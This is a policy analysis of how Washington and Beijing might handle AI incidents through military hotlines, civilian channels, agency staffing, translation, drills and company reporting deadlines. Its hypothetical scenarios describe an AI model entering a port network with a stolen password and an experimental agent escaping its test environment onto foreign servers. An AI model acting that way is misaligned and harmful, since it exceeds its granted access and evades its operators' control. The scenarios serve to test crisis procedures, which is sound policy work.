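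The reply is a more serious source of delay. The side that receives a request should answer it in writing within 24 hours, and may decline. The crisis exception removes the caller's notice period but does not shorten those 24 hours. If an American commander requested a call minutes after losing contact with a vessel, the PLA could wait until the next day to decline and still follow the procedure. Elmgren and Koh are therefore right that the link may be too slow for AI incidents, but because of the time allowed for a reply rather than the notice rule.

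The annex offers some ways to save time. If the person the caller wants is unavailable, either side may propose someone else, including a more junior official. If the secure link is down, they can consider using an ordinary telephone. But the whole procedure is voluntary, and it is for arranging a conversation between particular people, whereas an incident notification needs only a duty officer at each end.

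The request form could partly make up for this. The caller has to state the date, the type of line, the names and titles of both speakers, the reason for the call, and a preferred and an alternative time. An officer could use the "reason" field to report that two uncrewed vessels have stopped responding, that nobody ordered them to change course, and that the navy is trying to recover them. The PLA would then have the message even if it refused the call.

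### Which calls got through

After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered, according to Elmgren and Koh. Clinton, who said the bombing was a mistake, did not speak to Jiang until about a week later. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the hotline also went unanswered after the Hainan collision in 2001, when the Chinese pilot died and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. In both cases Washington was trying to explain an event that Beijing might have taken as deliberate. Ruhl wants an AI hotline for the same purpose.

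The best-known success is General Mark Milley's reassurance to his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, in October 2020. Ruhl writes that Milley reportedly used the Defense Telephone Link. Milley later told senators that he had coordinated his calls to Li with the Defense Department's civilian leaders. The two generals had reportedly known each other for about five years, so Li had some basis for judging Milley. The call is good evidence that the link can carry a statement about intent. It is little evidence of the link's speed, because no incident was under way and the call could probably have waited two days without harm.

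China did not formally suspend the link during the dispute over Pelosi's visit in August 2022, but Elmgren and Koh say it lay dormant and that Beijing's cancellation of related military talks made it effectively unusable. In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defence secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and China refused. Its defence ministry said the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

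In the 2023 episode, Austin's request reached the right office and somebody decided to refuse it, though people often describe it as another unanswered call. Better equipment or a larger night shift might help when nobody is there to answer, but neither would have changed that decision.

The public record probably makes the links look worse than they are. Ruhl points out that most crisis communications are classified, and a government has more reason to publicise a rival's refusal than a successful private call. Even so, three of these five episodes began with an American military action that angered Beijing, and China at first declined to talk each time. An AI system that damaged something in China would put American officials in much the same position.

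### Cyber links with China and Russia

The closest thing to a civilian AI line that the United States and China have tried is a cyber arrangement from the September 2015 summit between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping. Each government promised a timely response when the other asked for help with malicious cyber activity, and they planned a hotline for complaints that a request had stalled. The arrangement was for police and prosecutors, and it came with a dialogue between senior officials responsible for law enforcement and cyber security. emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red Cyberphone* (2015) likened it to the nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow, but that comparison overstated what the governments had agreed.

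That dialogue met three times before Obama left office. The Trump administration replaced it with a broader one on law enforcement and cyber security, which met in October 2017 and then lapsed. There is little public record of the hotline, and no well-known case in which it helped during a cyber emergency. It appears to have faded from neglect. A new AI channel could easily fade in the same way if a later administration lost interest in the dialogue around it.

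The United States took a different approach with Russia. In June 2013 Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three cyber links, each for a different kind of message. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical information about malicious software. Officials could send formal notifications through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which already exchanged messages about missiles around the clock. For crises, a direct voice line would connect the White House cyber security coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council.

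In October 2016 the Obama administration used the notification link to warn Moscow against interfering in the American presidential election. The message arrived, but nobody outside the Russian government can say whether it changed anything. It was also an accusation, the sort of message Elmgren and Koh want to keep off an AI channel. The useful part of the 2013 arrangement is its division of labour. Engineers could compare malicious code without involving the Kremlin, and the notification link used an office that was already staffed around the clock.

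### Would a new civilian line do better?

Elmgren and Koh argue that existing links fall short in speed, expertise, procedures and resilience. They are right about expertise. The Defense Telephone Link connects people who can discuss where a ship is and who commands it. If a model were copying itself between data centres, the people at both ends would have to find somebody who understood the problem. The annex would allow a defence ministry to name an engineer as the speaker, but the ministry is unlikely to have one who knows a commercial model.

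A new line would be faster only if the governments gave it a faster procedure. They could require an acknowledgement within, say, 15 minutes and let duty officers send facts without waiting for named officials to agree on a time. But they could also make the same changes to the military procedure. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification* (2014) provides for periodic and ad hoc consultations, where the two sides may discuss adding annexes. They added the crisis annex within a year of the memorandum, so there is a precedent for requesting an annex on AI incidents.

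Elmgren and Koh also note that neither government has shared definitions or procedures for AI incidents. Somebody has to write those definitions whichever line carries the message. A separate channel might make the drafting easier, because civilian officials could leave out weapons. The military memorandum has the advantage of an existing annual review, in which the two sides assess their notifications, including calls on the telephone link, and discuss the circumstances of the calls they proposed. Any AI channel would benefit from a similar review.

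The argument from resilience is that military links are especially exposed to political disputes. It has some merit, since both Washington and Beijing have cut military contacts to show displeasure. The United States suspended them after the Tiananmen crackdown in 1989 and began to restore them only in 1993, according to Kan's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2008).

Civilian status has offered limited protection, though. The line that went unanswered in 1999 and 2001 belonged to the presidents, not the armed forces. Only three of the eight measures Beijing announced in retaliation for Pelosi's visit in 2022 concerned military talks. The other five suspended cooperation on illegal migration, criminal legal assistance, transnational crime, narcotics and climate change. Civilian work did not always recover sooner than military contacts. Climate talks resumed after about three months, but cooperation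 on narcotics and senior military contacts both took until late 2023.

The present AI talks have a different weakness. Because they are part of the trade consultations, a dispute over tariffs could easily disrupt them, though one over ships or Taiwan is less likely to. Stanciuc reports that the American side kept chip export controls out of the September proposal. This removes one obvious subject for bargaining, but Beijing could still cancel a meeting over the controls.

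A civilian line therefore looks more useful for its expertise than for its resilience. It would probably stay open during some disputes that closed the military link, but it might fail during others that did not.

### Would the current links be enough?

Ruhl would accept existing hotlines in place of a new one, and hopes that using them for AI incidents would also strengthen a shared habit of calling. After the May summit, Xi endorsed existing links in general terms, saying that the two sides should make good use of their "political-diplomatic and military communication channels". Elmgren and Koh treat this remark as a possible good sign.

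Extending an existing line to cover AI would save little on equipment. The Defense Telephone Link took less than six weeks to install once officials had signed the agreement, and text messages between two staffed offices would need little more than secure computers. Staffing a line and negotiating its terms take more resources. Adding AI to the topics an existing agreement covers may shorten the negotiation, because the two sides have already settled matters such as secure equipment, written requests and annual reviews.

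An AI channel added to existing links would inherit both good and bad habits. Officers already know the procedure and have some practice in using it, which they would take years to gain on a new line. But they have also learned to treat a call as a political favour that one side can withhold. If Washington wanted to report a minor fault in a logistics model, Beijing might first consider whether accepting a call from the Pentagon would look like forgiveness for something else. Ruhl hopes that routine AI messages would gradually weaken this habit, but the habit might keep such messages from becoming routine.

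A better argument for a single line is that two lines can carry conflicting accounts of the same incident. Early on, a navy might believe that its vessel had a broken radio while the company that supplied the software suspected an intruder. If each account went to Beijing through a different office, Chinese officials could reasonably wonder which one was a lie. With a single line, somebody would have to compare the versions before sending one, though this would not ensure that it was accurate.

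Direct access to commanders is the main reason to keep military incidents on military links. The PLA answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, not to the civilian ministries. A message sent to a civilian agency would have to pass into a separate chain of command before it could influence a captain facing an approaching American vessel. The Defense Telephone Link avoids that step because it reaches the military directly. In September 2024, the American commander in the Indo-Pacific also spoke to the head of the PLA's Southern Theatre Command, which set a precedent for calls between the commanders whose forces encounter each other.

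The same access can do harm in civilian incidents. Suppose the Pentagon called China's defence ministry to report that a company's model had broken into a Chinese hospital's computers. Even if the call were honest, the ministry would wonder why the American military knew about the break-in and what part it had played. A call from a civilian office would raise fewer such questions. This seems a better reason for a separate line than any general claim that civilian channels survive political disputes.

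### Dividing incidents between two lines

Both arguments support a mixed design. The two governments seem to be moving towards one, since the military memorandum they planned in September is separate from the AI channel. American and Chinese defence officials, led by Cynthia Carras and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, met in Washington on 2 and 3 November for their annual working group on crisis communications. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that they discussed additional channels and quicker ways to communicate. The American account of the meeting does not mention AI.

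Godek and Elmgren would keep only "military AI issues in the physical world" on the existing defence channels and leave the rest, including military cyber security, to their new standing dialogue. The boundary depends on where an incident takes place as well as on who runs the system. An incident involving an uncrewed warship would go to the defence channels. One involving a company's model in a hospital network would go to the dialogue, as would one involving a military cyber agent that had escaped into a power grid, since the agent has no physical presence.

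Sorting by operator would give a different answer in that last case. A call about the military agent would go to the defence line, because the armed forces ran the agent and their commanders could probably stop it. This has the advantage of reaching the people who might retaliate, but Chinese officials would have to know who operated the agent before choosing a line, and they probably would not know. Godek and Elmgren's rule is easier for the victim to apply, because an official can usually tell whether the trouble is a ship or an intruder in a network.

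The rule does not clearly cover a civilian machine that causes a military problem, such as a survey drone that drifts over a naval base. The defence line would be the sensible choice, because the sailors at the base will decide whether to shoot the drone down.

### An event that belongs to both

Some incidents will not fit on either side of the boundary. Suppose the US Navy uses a company's AI model to plan routes for uncrewed vessels and order their supplies. After a faulty update, the model sends two vessels towards a Chinese patrol ship. It also uses a stolen password to enter a Chinese port's computers, apparently looking for information about fuel.

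PLA officers see the vessels on radar, while the port's technicians see an intrusion coming from an American cloud provider. Either event alone might be taken for a malfunction or a crime, but together they look rather like the start of an attack in which somebody disables a port and then sends in the ships.

If officials follow a strict division, the navy asks for a call on the Defense Telephone Link about its vessels. The company tells a civilian office about the port, and that office sends a notification on the AI channel. Neither message mentions the other event, because neither sender knows about it. Both senders are honest, but the Chinese officials who compare the two messages a few hours later may conclude that the navy tried to hide the intrusion.

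A mixed design can avoid this with a few working rules:

- Either line accepts a first report of any AI incident, and the office that receives it passes it on. Nobody rejects a message for arriving on the wrong line.
- If armed forces might respond, the caller contacts the defence line immediately, whoever operates the system.
- Each incident has one reference number, and both lines carry the same short statement of what the sender knows.
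- The sender notes on each line what it has sent on the other.

Under these rules, American officials would first compare what the navy and the company had reported. The Pentagon would then request a crisis call without notice and state in the "reason" field that a software fault had sent two vessels off course, that nobody had ordered an attack, and that the same software had entered a port network. The civilian office would send the same statement with technical details, such as the internet addresses for the port's technicians to block. The technicians could start work straight away, whether or not a Chinese general had agreed to speak to an American one.

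Using both lines also gives some protection if one call is refused. If China's defence ministry declined the call, as it did in 2023, the civilian office in Beijing would still have the explanation about the vessels and could pass it to the military. Chinese officials could even show their anger by refusing the Pentagon's call while continuing to exchange technical messages. That would frustrate the Pentagon, but it would be much safer than having only one line and getting no answer on it.

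But the joint statement reveals more than either message alone. It would tell Beijing that the navy depended on a particular company's model and that one bad update could affect both its vessels and its supply system. Some American officers would want to describe only a navigation fault and not mention the port. The omission might go unnoticed, but if Chinese investigators later found the same software behind both events, they would have little reason to believe the next explanation. For an incident that could start a fight between two ships, the joint statement is probably worth what it reveals. For a smaller one, Washington might reasonably fix the fault without disclosing the connection.

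The military memorandum would be a natural place for a sentence allowing defence officials to accept and pass on AI incident messages. Its text was still under negotiation in mid-November. The Russian magazine Profile, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that divisions within the US administration had slowed the talks and that the two sides were trying to reach agreement before the Shenzhen summit. Xinhua's account of the meeting there reports Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but does not mention the memorandum. Adding a sentence about AI would be a small change, but negotiators who are already divided may not want another point to settle.

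## Who would answer: agencies, authority and technical staff

The civilian offices in that example do not appear to exist yet. Neither of the two governments has publicly named a host for the AI channel since September.

### Five jobs at each end

A working channel needs people at each end to do five jobs:

- A duty officer receives messages at any hour, acknowledges them and knows whom to wake.
- A translator turns them into the other language without changing how serious they sound.
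- A technical assessor judges whether a report makes sense and what is missing from it.
- A senior contact can reach the political leadership quickly.
- Somebody with authority to act can order a company, a network operator or a military unit to do something.

Keeping one post filled at all hours takes at least five people, because a week has 168 hours and staff take holidays. If the duty officers can read the other country's language well enough to make a first translation, a minimal office might need only five or six people on shifts. The assessor and the senior contact could be on call at home if each has a deputy.

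Who has authority to act depends on the incident. A cloud company can shut down a server, a naval commander can order a ship to keep its distance, and police can seize a computer. The office therefore needs an up-to-date list of who can take each action, with telephone numbers that reach them outside working hours.

The assessor's work differs for outgoing and incoming messages. For an outgoing message, the assessor has to get facts from a company that is still investigating. For an incoming one, the assessor has to read a stranger's account, notice what it leaves out and ask for it.

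### Expertise in one place, authority in another

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments. The people who know most about testing advanced models often have no regulatory or political power, while the officials with power mostly cannot evaluate a model. The think tank found no agency in either country that combined technical evaluation, national security review, an understanding of the effects on industry, diplomacy, and authorisation by political leaders.

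They based this on mandates and appointments, and they had the dialogue in mind more than an emergency line. Talks that might set limits on models would need most of those functions represented, but an incident channel needs fewer. An ambulance dispatcher cannot perform surgery but knows which hospital to alert. For a channel, the gap between experts and decision-makers is dangerous mainly if they have not arranged how to reach each other at night.

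### The American candidates

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, has more experience testing frontier models than any other US agency. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their advanced models, so its staff would probably know which engineers to call. Elmgren and Koh point out that the administration's AI Action Plan also directs CAISI to set standards for responding to AI incidents. But its agreements with companies are voluntary. It can make recommendations, not license a model, delay a release or order anyone to switch a system off.

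In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new leader, Collin Burns, after four days because of Burns's earlier work for Anthropic, which was in dispute with the administration. The Commerce Department then turned to Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while they carried out the new executive order on advanced models. Asia Society says the company agreements have strengthened the case for a much larger budget, since CAISI now has to evaluate systems that cost billions of dollars to train. Staffing a hotline at night would add to CAISI's costs.

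Its staff have also had little serious contact with Chinese safety researchers, so the assessors at the two ends would probably be strangers.

The State Department has the diplomats and the secure links, but not the engineers. Elmgren and Koh expect its new Bureau of Emerging Threats to deal with AI models that have advanced cyber capabilities. Another bureau handles arms control, deterrence and strategic stability, so even if the department ran the hotline, someone would have to decide which bureau answers it.

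The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, has technical skill and influence, and its director also leads US Cyber Command. But it would be a poor choice to make the call. The NSA deliberately enters Chinese networks, so Beijing would have reason to doubt its explanation that an American model had entered one by accident. Asia Society also doubts that an intelligence organisation belongs in the early rounds of the dialogue.

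The channel would still need the NSA's help. A State Department officer might sincerely deny that an intrusion was an American operation because nobody had told the department about it. Only the intelligence agencies and Cyber Command could prevent this mistake, and they might prefer to say nothing.

The Energy Department has narrower expertise. Since April 2024, its National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. These specialists would be essential if a model had given that kind of help, though much of what they know is classified and could not go into a message to Beijing.

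The June executive order creates a similar difficulty for cyber incidents. National security agencies, working with CAISI, are to set a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and a model that reaches it counts as a "covered frontier model". An American officer might therefore be unable to tell Beijing how capable an escaped model was, which is probably what Beijing would most want to know. The Office of the National Cyber Director played a large part in drafting the order and wants to lead on frontier models too, although it usually works on network defence.

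### The Chinese candidates

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) comes closest to combining technical knowledge with authority. It requires security assessments from developers of large language models, decides through registration which generative AI services can operate, and works with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency team. Its head since 2018, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. Much of the agency's work concerns what people can read and post online, so its staff may have had much less practice at judging whether an AI agent has escaped from a test.

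The Foreign Ministry would be the natural choice to speak for China. According to Asia Society, however, it lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the agencies that manage AI, and it relies heavily on outside experts such as those at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. More than one of its departments could handle the channel. The North American department led the Geneva delegation in 2024, but the ministry's arms control chief, Sun Xiaobo, co-chaired China's AI dialogue with Britain and coordinates the ministry's work on AI.

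The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology sets technical standards and oversees telecoms companies, so it might get a network operator to act fastest. The Ministry of Public Security regulates companies' network security and can enforce its rules. The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and, like the NSA, may know the most about an intrusion and be the least willing to discuss it with foreigners.

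Much of the technical talent works outside these ministries. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), unveiled in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions. It has no official powers and does not test models itself, though several members do. One member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a framework for managing frontier AI risks with Concordia AI in July 2025. Another, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner for American officials. CnAISDA's members could supply assessors on call, but nobody at the association itself could speak for the Chinese government.

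### State and CAISI, the Foreign Ministry and CAC

Elmgren and Koh suggest, as one option, that the State Department lead in hosting the channel on the American side with CAISI's support, and that the Foreign Ministry host it with CAC on the Chinese side. The table compares what each pair of agencies could do.

| Job | State and CAISI | Foreign Ministry and CAC |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at any hour | State already runs a round-the-clock centre for nuclear notifications | Neither has announced a desk for AI alerts |
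| Translate | State's linguists, once they have learned the technical terms | The Foreign Ministry's linguists, with the same training |
| Judge a technical report | CAISI, with help from the developer | CAC's technical bodies, perhaps with a CnAISDA member |
| Reach the leadership | The secretary of state | CAC, through the Party commission above it |
| Order action | Neither can command a developer or the armed forces | CAC can act against AI services but cannot command the armed forces |

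The Chinese pair of agencies would have more domestic authority than the American pair, though their formal roles are similar. CAC could order a Chinese developer to suspend a service, while State and CAISI would have to ask an American developer to do so. If Chinese officials did not understand this difference, they might mistake a delay for bad faith when the State Department was waiting for a company's lawyers to respond.

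Elmgren and Koh also consider making CAC the lead host in China, which would connect the line directly to technical staff and save a step in every message. They would deal with CAC as a state body, since it is also a Party organ under a second name. However, the Foreign Ministry has more experience wording messages for foreign governments, and American politicians might find it a more acceptable partner than a regulator with ties to the propaganda system.

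The model for the American end is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to open one each, and the two centres began by exchanging notices of missile launches, including those required by the 1971 accidents agreement. The messages follow fixed formats, so officers need not compose a diplomatic letter each time. A State Department official directs the American centre, and the deputy is a senior active-duty military officer, traditionally from the Air Force. Elmgren and Koh suggest an AI Risk Reduction Center with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI.

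The change of deputy matters because the Air Force operates the country's land-based nuclear missiles. The nuclear centre's deputy therefore comes from an organisation that can explain a launch or stop one. CAISI operates none of the models it tests, so a CAISI deputy could explain an incident but would need a company or the Pentagon to end it. The AI centre would probably also want a military liaison officer and a standing arrangement with the developers.

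The nuclear centres are good evidence that two rivals can keep a small notification office going for decades. They are weaker evidence that such an office would work in an emergency, because most of their messages concern planned or routine events. An officer can prepare notice of a missile test days ahead, but a company may not learn that an AI agent has escaped until an outsider complains.

### Treasury, He Lifeng and Cai Qi

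The Treasury currently leads the talks, mostly because the AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. According to China Daily, US trade representative Jamieson Greer joined Bessent and He Lifeng at the September meeting. After Shenzhen, Bessent was still the official explaining what the presidents had agreed, even on military AI, Reuters reported.

Bessent has long been interested in AI, but the Treasury has not usually played a major role in AI policy. Asia Society expects his small staff to be stretched by the other agencies that want to take part. The Treasury would be a sensible first contact if a model disrupted banks or payment systems. For most other incidents, it would have to pass the message to someone with the relevant expertise.

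The Treasury therefore looks better suited to sponsoring the channel than to running it. Bessent is well placed to tell CAISI, State and the NSA which of them must answer calls, and He Lifeng could press for a similar decision in Beijing. But his main responsibilities are finance and trade, and Asia Society warns that formal negotiators may not control the Chinese institutions that matter most, particularly the security services and the military.

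This may help explain why China was reportedly considering sending Cai Qi to the talks, as MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in July. Cai is Xi's chief of staff and the fifth-ranking member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership group. He also has positions on the Party's national security commission and on the cyberspace commission that supervises CAC. He Lifeng led the Chinese side in September instead, and there is no public sign that Cai has taken over.

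MacCarthy and Schonander worry that Cai's presence would make a technical exchange political. They cite Paul Triolo's view that such authority helps only if both governments also bring people who understand cyber security, intelligence work and AI laboratories. That seems right for the dialogue, but in an emergency Cai's place above CAC could be an advantage, because a warning from CAC staff could reach Xi without passing through several ministries. Cai would not need to attend meetings for this to work. The duty officer would need only an agreed way to reach his office, and the Americans would need some assurance that it existed.

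### One alert, from a company to a server

Suppose that at 3 pm on a Friday in Washington (4 am on Saturday in Beijing), an American developer discovers that an experimental AI agent has left its test environment. The agent has used stolen passwords to start programs on other companies' servers, including some that belong to a Chinese cloud provider. The developer tells CAISI within the hour.

A CAISI engineer asks whether the agent has copied the model's weights or is only sending requests to the model on the developer's computers. The developer does not know yet. If the agent is only sending requests, the developer can stop it by blocking them. If it has copied the weights, the model could keep running in China whatever the developer does.

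By 5 pm the State Department has drafted a message saying that "the company has contained a rogue agent after a safety incident". State asks the NSA whether any American operation is using the same servers. The Commerce Department would rather not name the company, and a White House lawyer worries that describing the model's abilities would reveal something about the classified benchmark. These concerns are all reasonable, but together they could easily delay the message until midnight.

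The Foreign Ministry's duty officer acknowledges it within minutes, but the translation goes badly:

- The usual Chinese term for an AI agent is *zhinengti*. A translator who normally handles security matters writes *tegong*, a secret agent.
- Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. A "safety incident" comes out as something that could equally be an attack.
- "Contained" becomes *kongzhi*, "controlled", as if the developer were directing the agent again.

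The Chinese version now reads as if an American company controls a rogue secret agent after a security incident. A good translator probably wouldn't make all these choices in one sentence, but even one could cause an hour's delay or send the message to the wrong ministry.

When the text reaches CAC, the assessor on call sees that it gives no server addresses. CAC has to send a request for them back through the Foreign Ministry, the State Department and CAISI to the developer. By now it is Saturday afternoon in Beijing and the small hours in Washington, where the CAISI engineer has gone home.

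Once Chinese officials receive the server addresses, someone has to tell the cloud provider to switch off the servers. CAC, the industry ministry and the police could each claim the job or leave it to the others. The Ministry of State Security might prefer to keep the servers running, because a copy of an advanced American model would be valuable. American officials could foresee this and might be tempted not to say whether the servers hold the model's weights, although the Chinese assessor needs to know this to judge the danger.

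Most of the lost time in this story went on clearance and follow-up questions, so a faster connection would save very little of it. The two governments could reduce both delays beforehand by letting the duty officer send a bare first notice without clearance and letting the two assessors talk directly once an incident is open. Each government could also name one agency to give orders to its own cloud providers. No procedure would remove the temptation to keep the model, but a prompt request to shut down particular servers would make it harder for Beijing to say later that it had not known what was on them.

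### Forms, glossaries and practice

A good form would have prevented several of these delays. Its drafters could use China's AI Safety Governance Framework as well as the Western schemes that Elmgren and Koh suggest as a basis for a shared template. Version 2.0 of the framework, which a national standards committee and CNCERT/CC issued in September 2025, covers cyber misuse, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and grades risks by seriousness. Asia Society considers it the closest thing China has to an official classification of frontier risks.

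For an escaped agent, the form might ask:

- Is the system still running, and can its operator stop it?
- Does it have its own copy of the model's weights: yes, no or unknown?
- Which servers, internet addresses or places should the recipient check?
- How sure is the sender, as a percentage range?
- What does the sender want the recipient to do?
- When will the next message come?

Boxes and numbers are less likely to be mistranslated than sentences. A percentage range also avoids phrases such as "moderate confidence", which have a particular meaning for American intelligence analysts but may have none for a Chinese engineer. For the free text, the governments could follow the practice on the Washington–Moscow hotline, where each side writes in its own language and the recipient translates. The recipient can then check the sender's exact words if the translation looks odd.

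A glossary should pair English and Chinese terms and give an example of each. "Loss of control" is a good first entry, because an engineer might use it for a program that ignored a stop command for four minutes, while a political leader might imagine a machine that nobody can ever stop. American and Chinese scientists published a similar joint glossary of nuclear security terms in 2008.

Diplomats sometimes have good reasons to leave a phrase vague. After the Hainan collision in 2001, the United States wrote that it was "very sorry" for the Chinese pilot's death and for landing without clearance. Washington maintained that this was not an apology, but the Chinese translation could be read as one. The ambiguity helped the two governments end the dispute and bring the American crew home. A duty officer deciding whether to disconnect a hospital needs precise wording, so political statements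 should go in a separate message.

Staff would also have to practise. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency, and Elmgren and Koh want regular exchanges to keep the channel working. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline have long sent test messages every hour, often passages from literature. These check the equipment and give the translators practice, but similar tests would not show whether an assessor could understand an AI incident report.

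A more demanding drill would use an invented report with something important missing, such as the server addresses. The organisers could then time how long the office took to acknowledge the report, ask for the missing fact, and reach somebody able to order action. They should hold some drills at weekends and without warning the assessors. If only the acknowledgement was quick, the fault would lie in the arrangements behind the duty desk.

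Every test message should be clearly labeled as an exercise in both languages. In January 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real attack and sent the public a warning of an incoming missile, which the state took 38 minutes to correct. The same mistake between two governments could cause the kind of alarm the channel is meant to prevent, so the first drills should be simple and announced in advance to the officers on both sides.

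## What AI companies would do

A drill can start from a finished report, but in a real event someone at the company that built the model will often have to write the first report. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has the logs of what the model did, and its engineers may be the only people who can interpret them. The government usually has no access to the logs or the engineers until the company contacts it.

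The developer will not always know first. If a model breaks into another company's network, the victim may notice before the developer does. A company that publishes its models' weights, as most Chinese developers do, has no logs of how other people use their copies.

### The jobs a company could do

A company's simplest job is to make the first report of an incident to its own government, whose officials then decide whether another government needs to know. If they call that government, one of the company's engineers could advise them during the call without speaking to the foreign side. The engineer could tell them, for example, whether an escaped agent can still reach the model.

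The company may also have to stop the system. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, asked developers whether they could. OpenAI replied that it can return a model to an earlier version worldwide or restrict what the model does, and that it has staff on call. It had already rolled back an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it could restore an earlier version within 12 hours and had held at least one full emergency drill in the past year. These are the companies' own descriptions, and the methods work only on models that a company still controls, so Z.ai could not roll back a published model that somebody else had downloaded.

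A company could also deal directly with foreign companies and officials. A Chinese cloud provider or an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China might call an American developer to ask which programs to stop. This would often be the fastest arrangement, but it raises most of the legal and political difficulties.

Z.ai also told the institute that it had 24-hour contacts at the government agencies responsible for particular risks, such as biological and cyber incidents. American developers have made narrower promises. The institute found that Anthropic had promised to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protections than the company's basic standard. Google DeepMind aimed to inform "appropriate government authorities" if a model posed a serious risk that the company had not reduced. Both promises concern what a model can do, so neither clearly covers an accident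 with a model that the government already knows about.

The White House's agreement with developers does not fill this gap. Six companies signed it in September 2026, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a self-regulatory framework. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety and to hire external auditors by 31 December. None of the dated commitments requires the companies to report incidents. The new teams could still help a crisis channel if each had a contact in Washington it could reach at night.

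### How long the rules let a company wait

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents to state officials within 72 hours. California may forward the reports it receives to the federal government but does not have to.

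The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cyber security breaches, including the theft of a model's weights. Signatories then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary.

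China's AI rules are less exact about timing. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to promptly remove illegal content and report it to the authorities, and separate rules on synthetic media require a "timely" report to CAC. These duties mostly concern what people can see online. China's general rules on cyber security incidents are stricter and probably more relevant to an escaped agent. Since November 2025 they have given most network operators four hours to report a relatively serious incident, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour.

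Fifteen days is a sensible deadline if a regulator wants a careful account, but far too long if another government might mistake the event for an attack. With a short deadline backed by fines, though, companies may become less willing to volunteer information. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* finds that few reporting systems in other industries both encourage learning and hold companies accountable, and suggests that governments may need a separate system for each.

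### From detection to a foreign government

Suppose the American agent from the earlier example escapes onto a Chinese cloud provider's servers, and its developer uses all the time the rules allow. The developer's monitoring raises an alarm, and engineers need six hours to confirm what has happened. The authority that receives the report takes a day to pass it to the national government, which needs eight hours to clear a message and send it abroad.

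The table adds these invented delays to the real deadlines, counting from the first alarm. In the first row, the company calls CAISI directly an hour after confirming the escape, so nobody has to forward the report. The Chinese row covers the reverse case, in which a Chinese developer's agent is on American servers.

| Reporting rule | First authority hears by | Other country hears by |
|---|---|---|
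| Voluntary call to CAISI | 7 hours | 15 hours |
| China's four-hour rule | 10 hours | 1 day 18 hours |
| SB 53, imminent danger (24 hours) | 1 day 6 hours | 2 days 14 hours |
| EU code, critical infrastructure (2 days) | 2 days 6 hours | 3 days 14 hours |
| RAISE Act (72 hours) | 3 days 6 hours | 4 days 14 hours |
| EU code, cyber security breach (5 days) | 5 days 6 hours | 6 days 14 hours |
| SB 53, ordinary limit (15 days) | 15 days 6 hours | 16 days 14 hours |

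The voluntary call would save almost four days compared with the New York deadline and almost 16 compared with California's ordinary one. These comparisons use the longest delays the rules permit, and a responsible company would probably report sooner. The European rows also assume that the EU would pass the report to the US government, which the code does not require.

In this example, though, the American company might not have to report the incident. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody has been hurt. The company could shut the agent down, say nothing and still comply with that part of the law. The Chinese provider would then see an intrusion from an American company and have no explanation for it.

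Even if the company calls voluntarily, there is a delay of 15 hours. The company could save most of the first six hours by calling CAISI as soon as the alarm sounds, though some of those calls would be false alarms. Washington could save most of the eight hours by letting a duty officer send a minimal notice without waiting for clearance.

A law could require developers to report in two stages. The developer would send a few lines within hours, with "cause unknown" as an acceptable answer, and a full report within 15 days. The law could exempt honest mistakes in the first message from penalties. This would address much of the Frontier Model Forum's objection to hasty deadlines.

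### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They are also withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they told the government.

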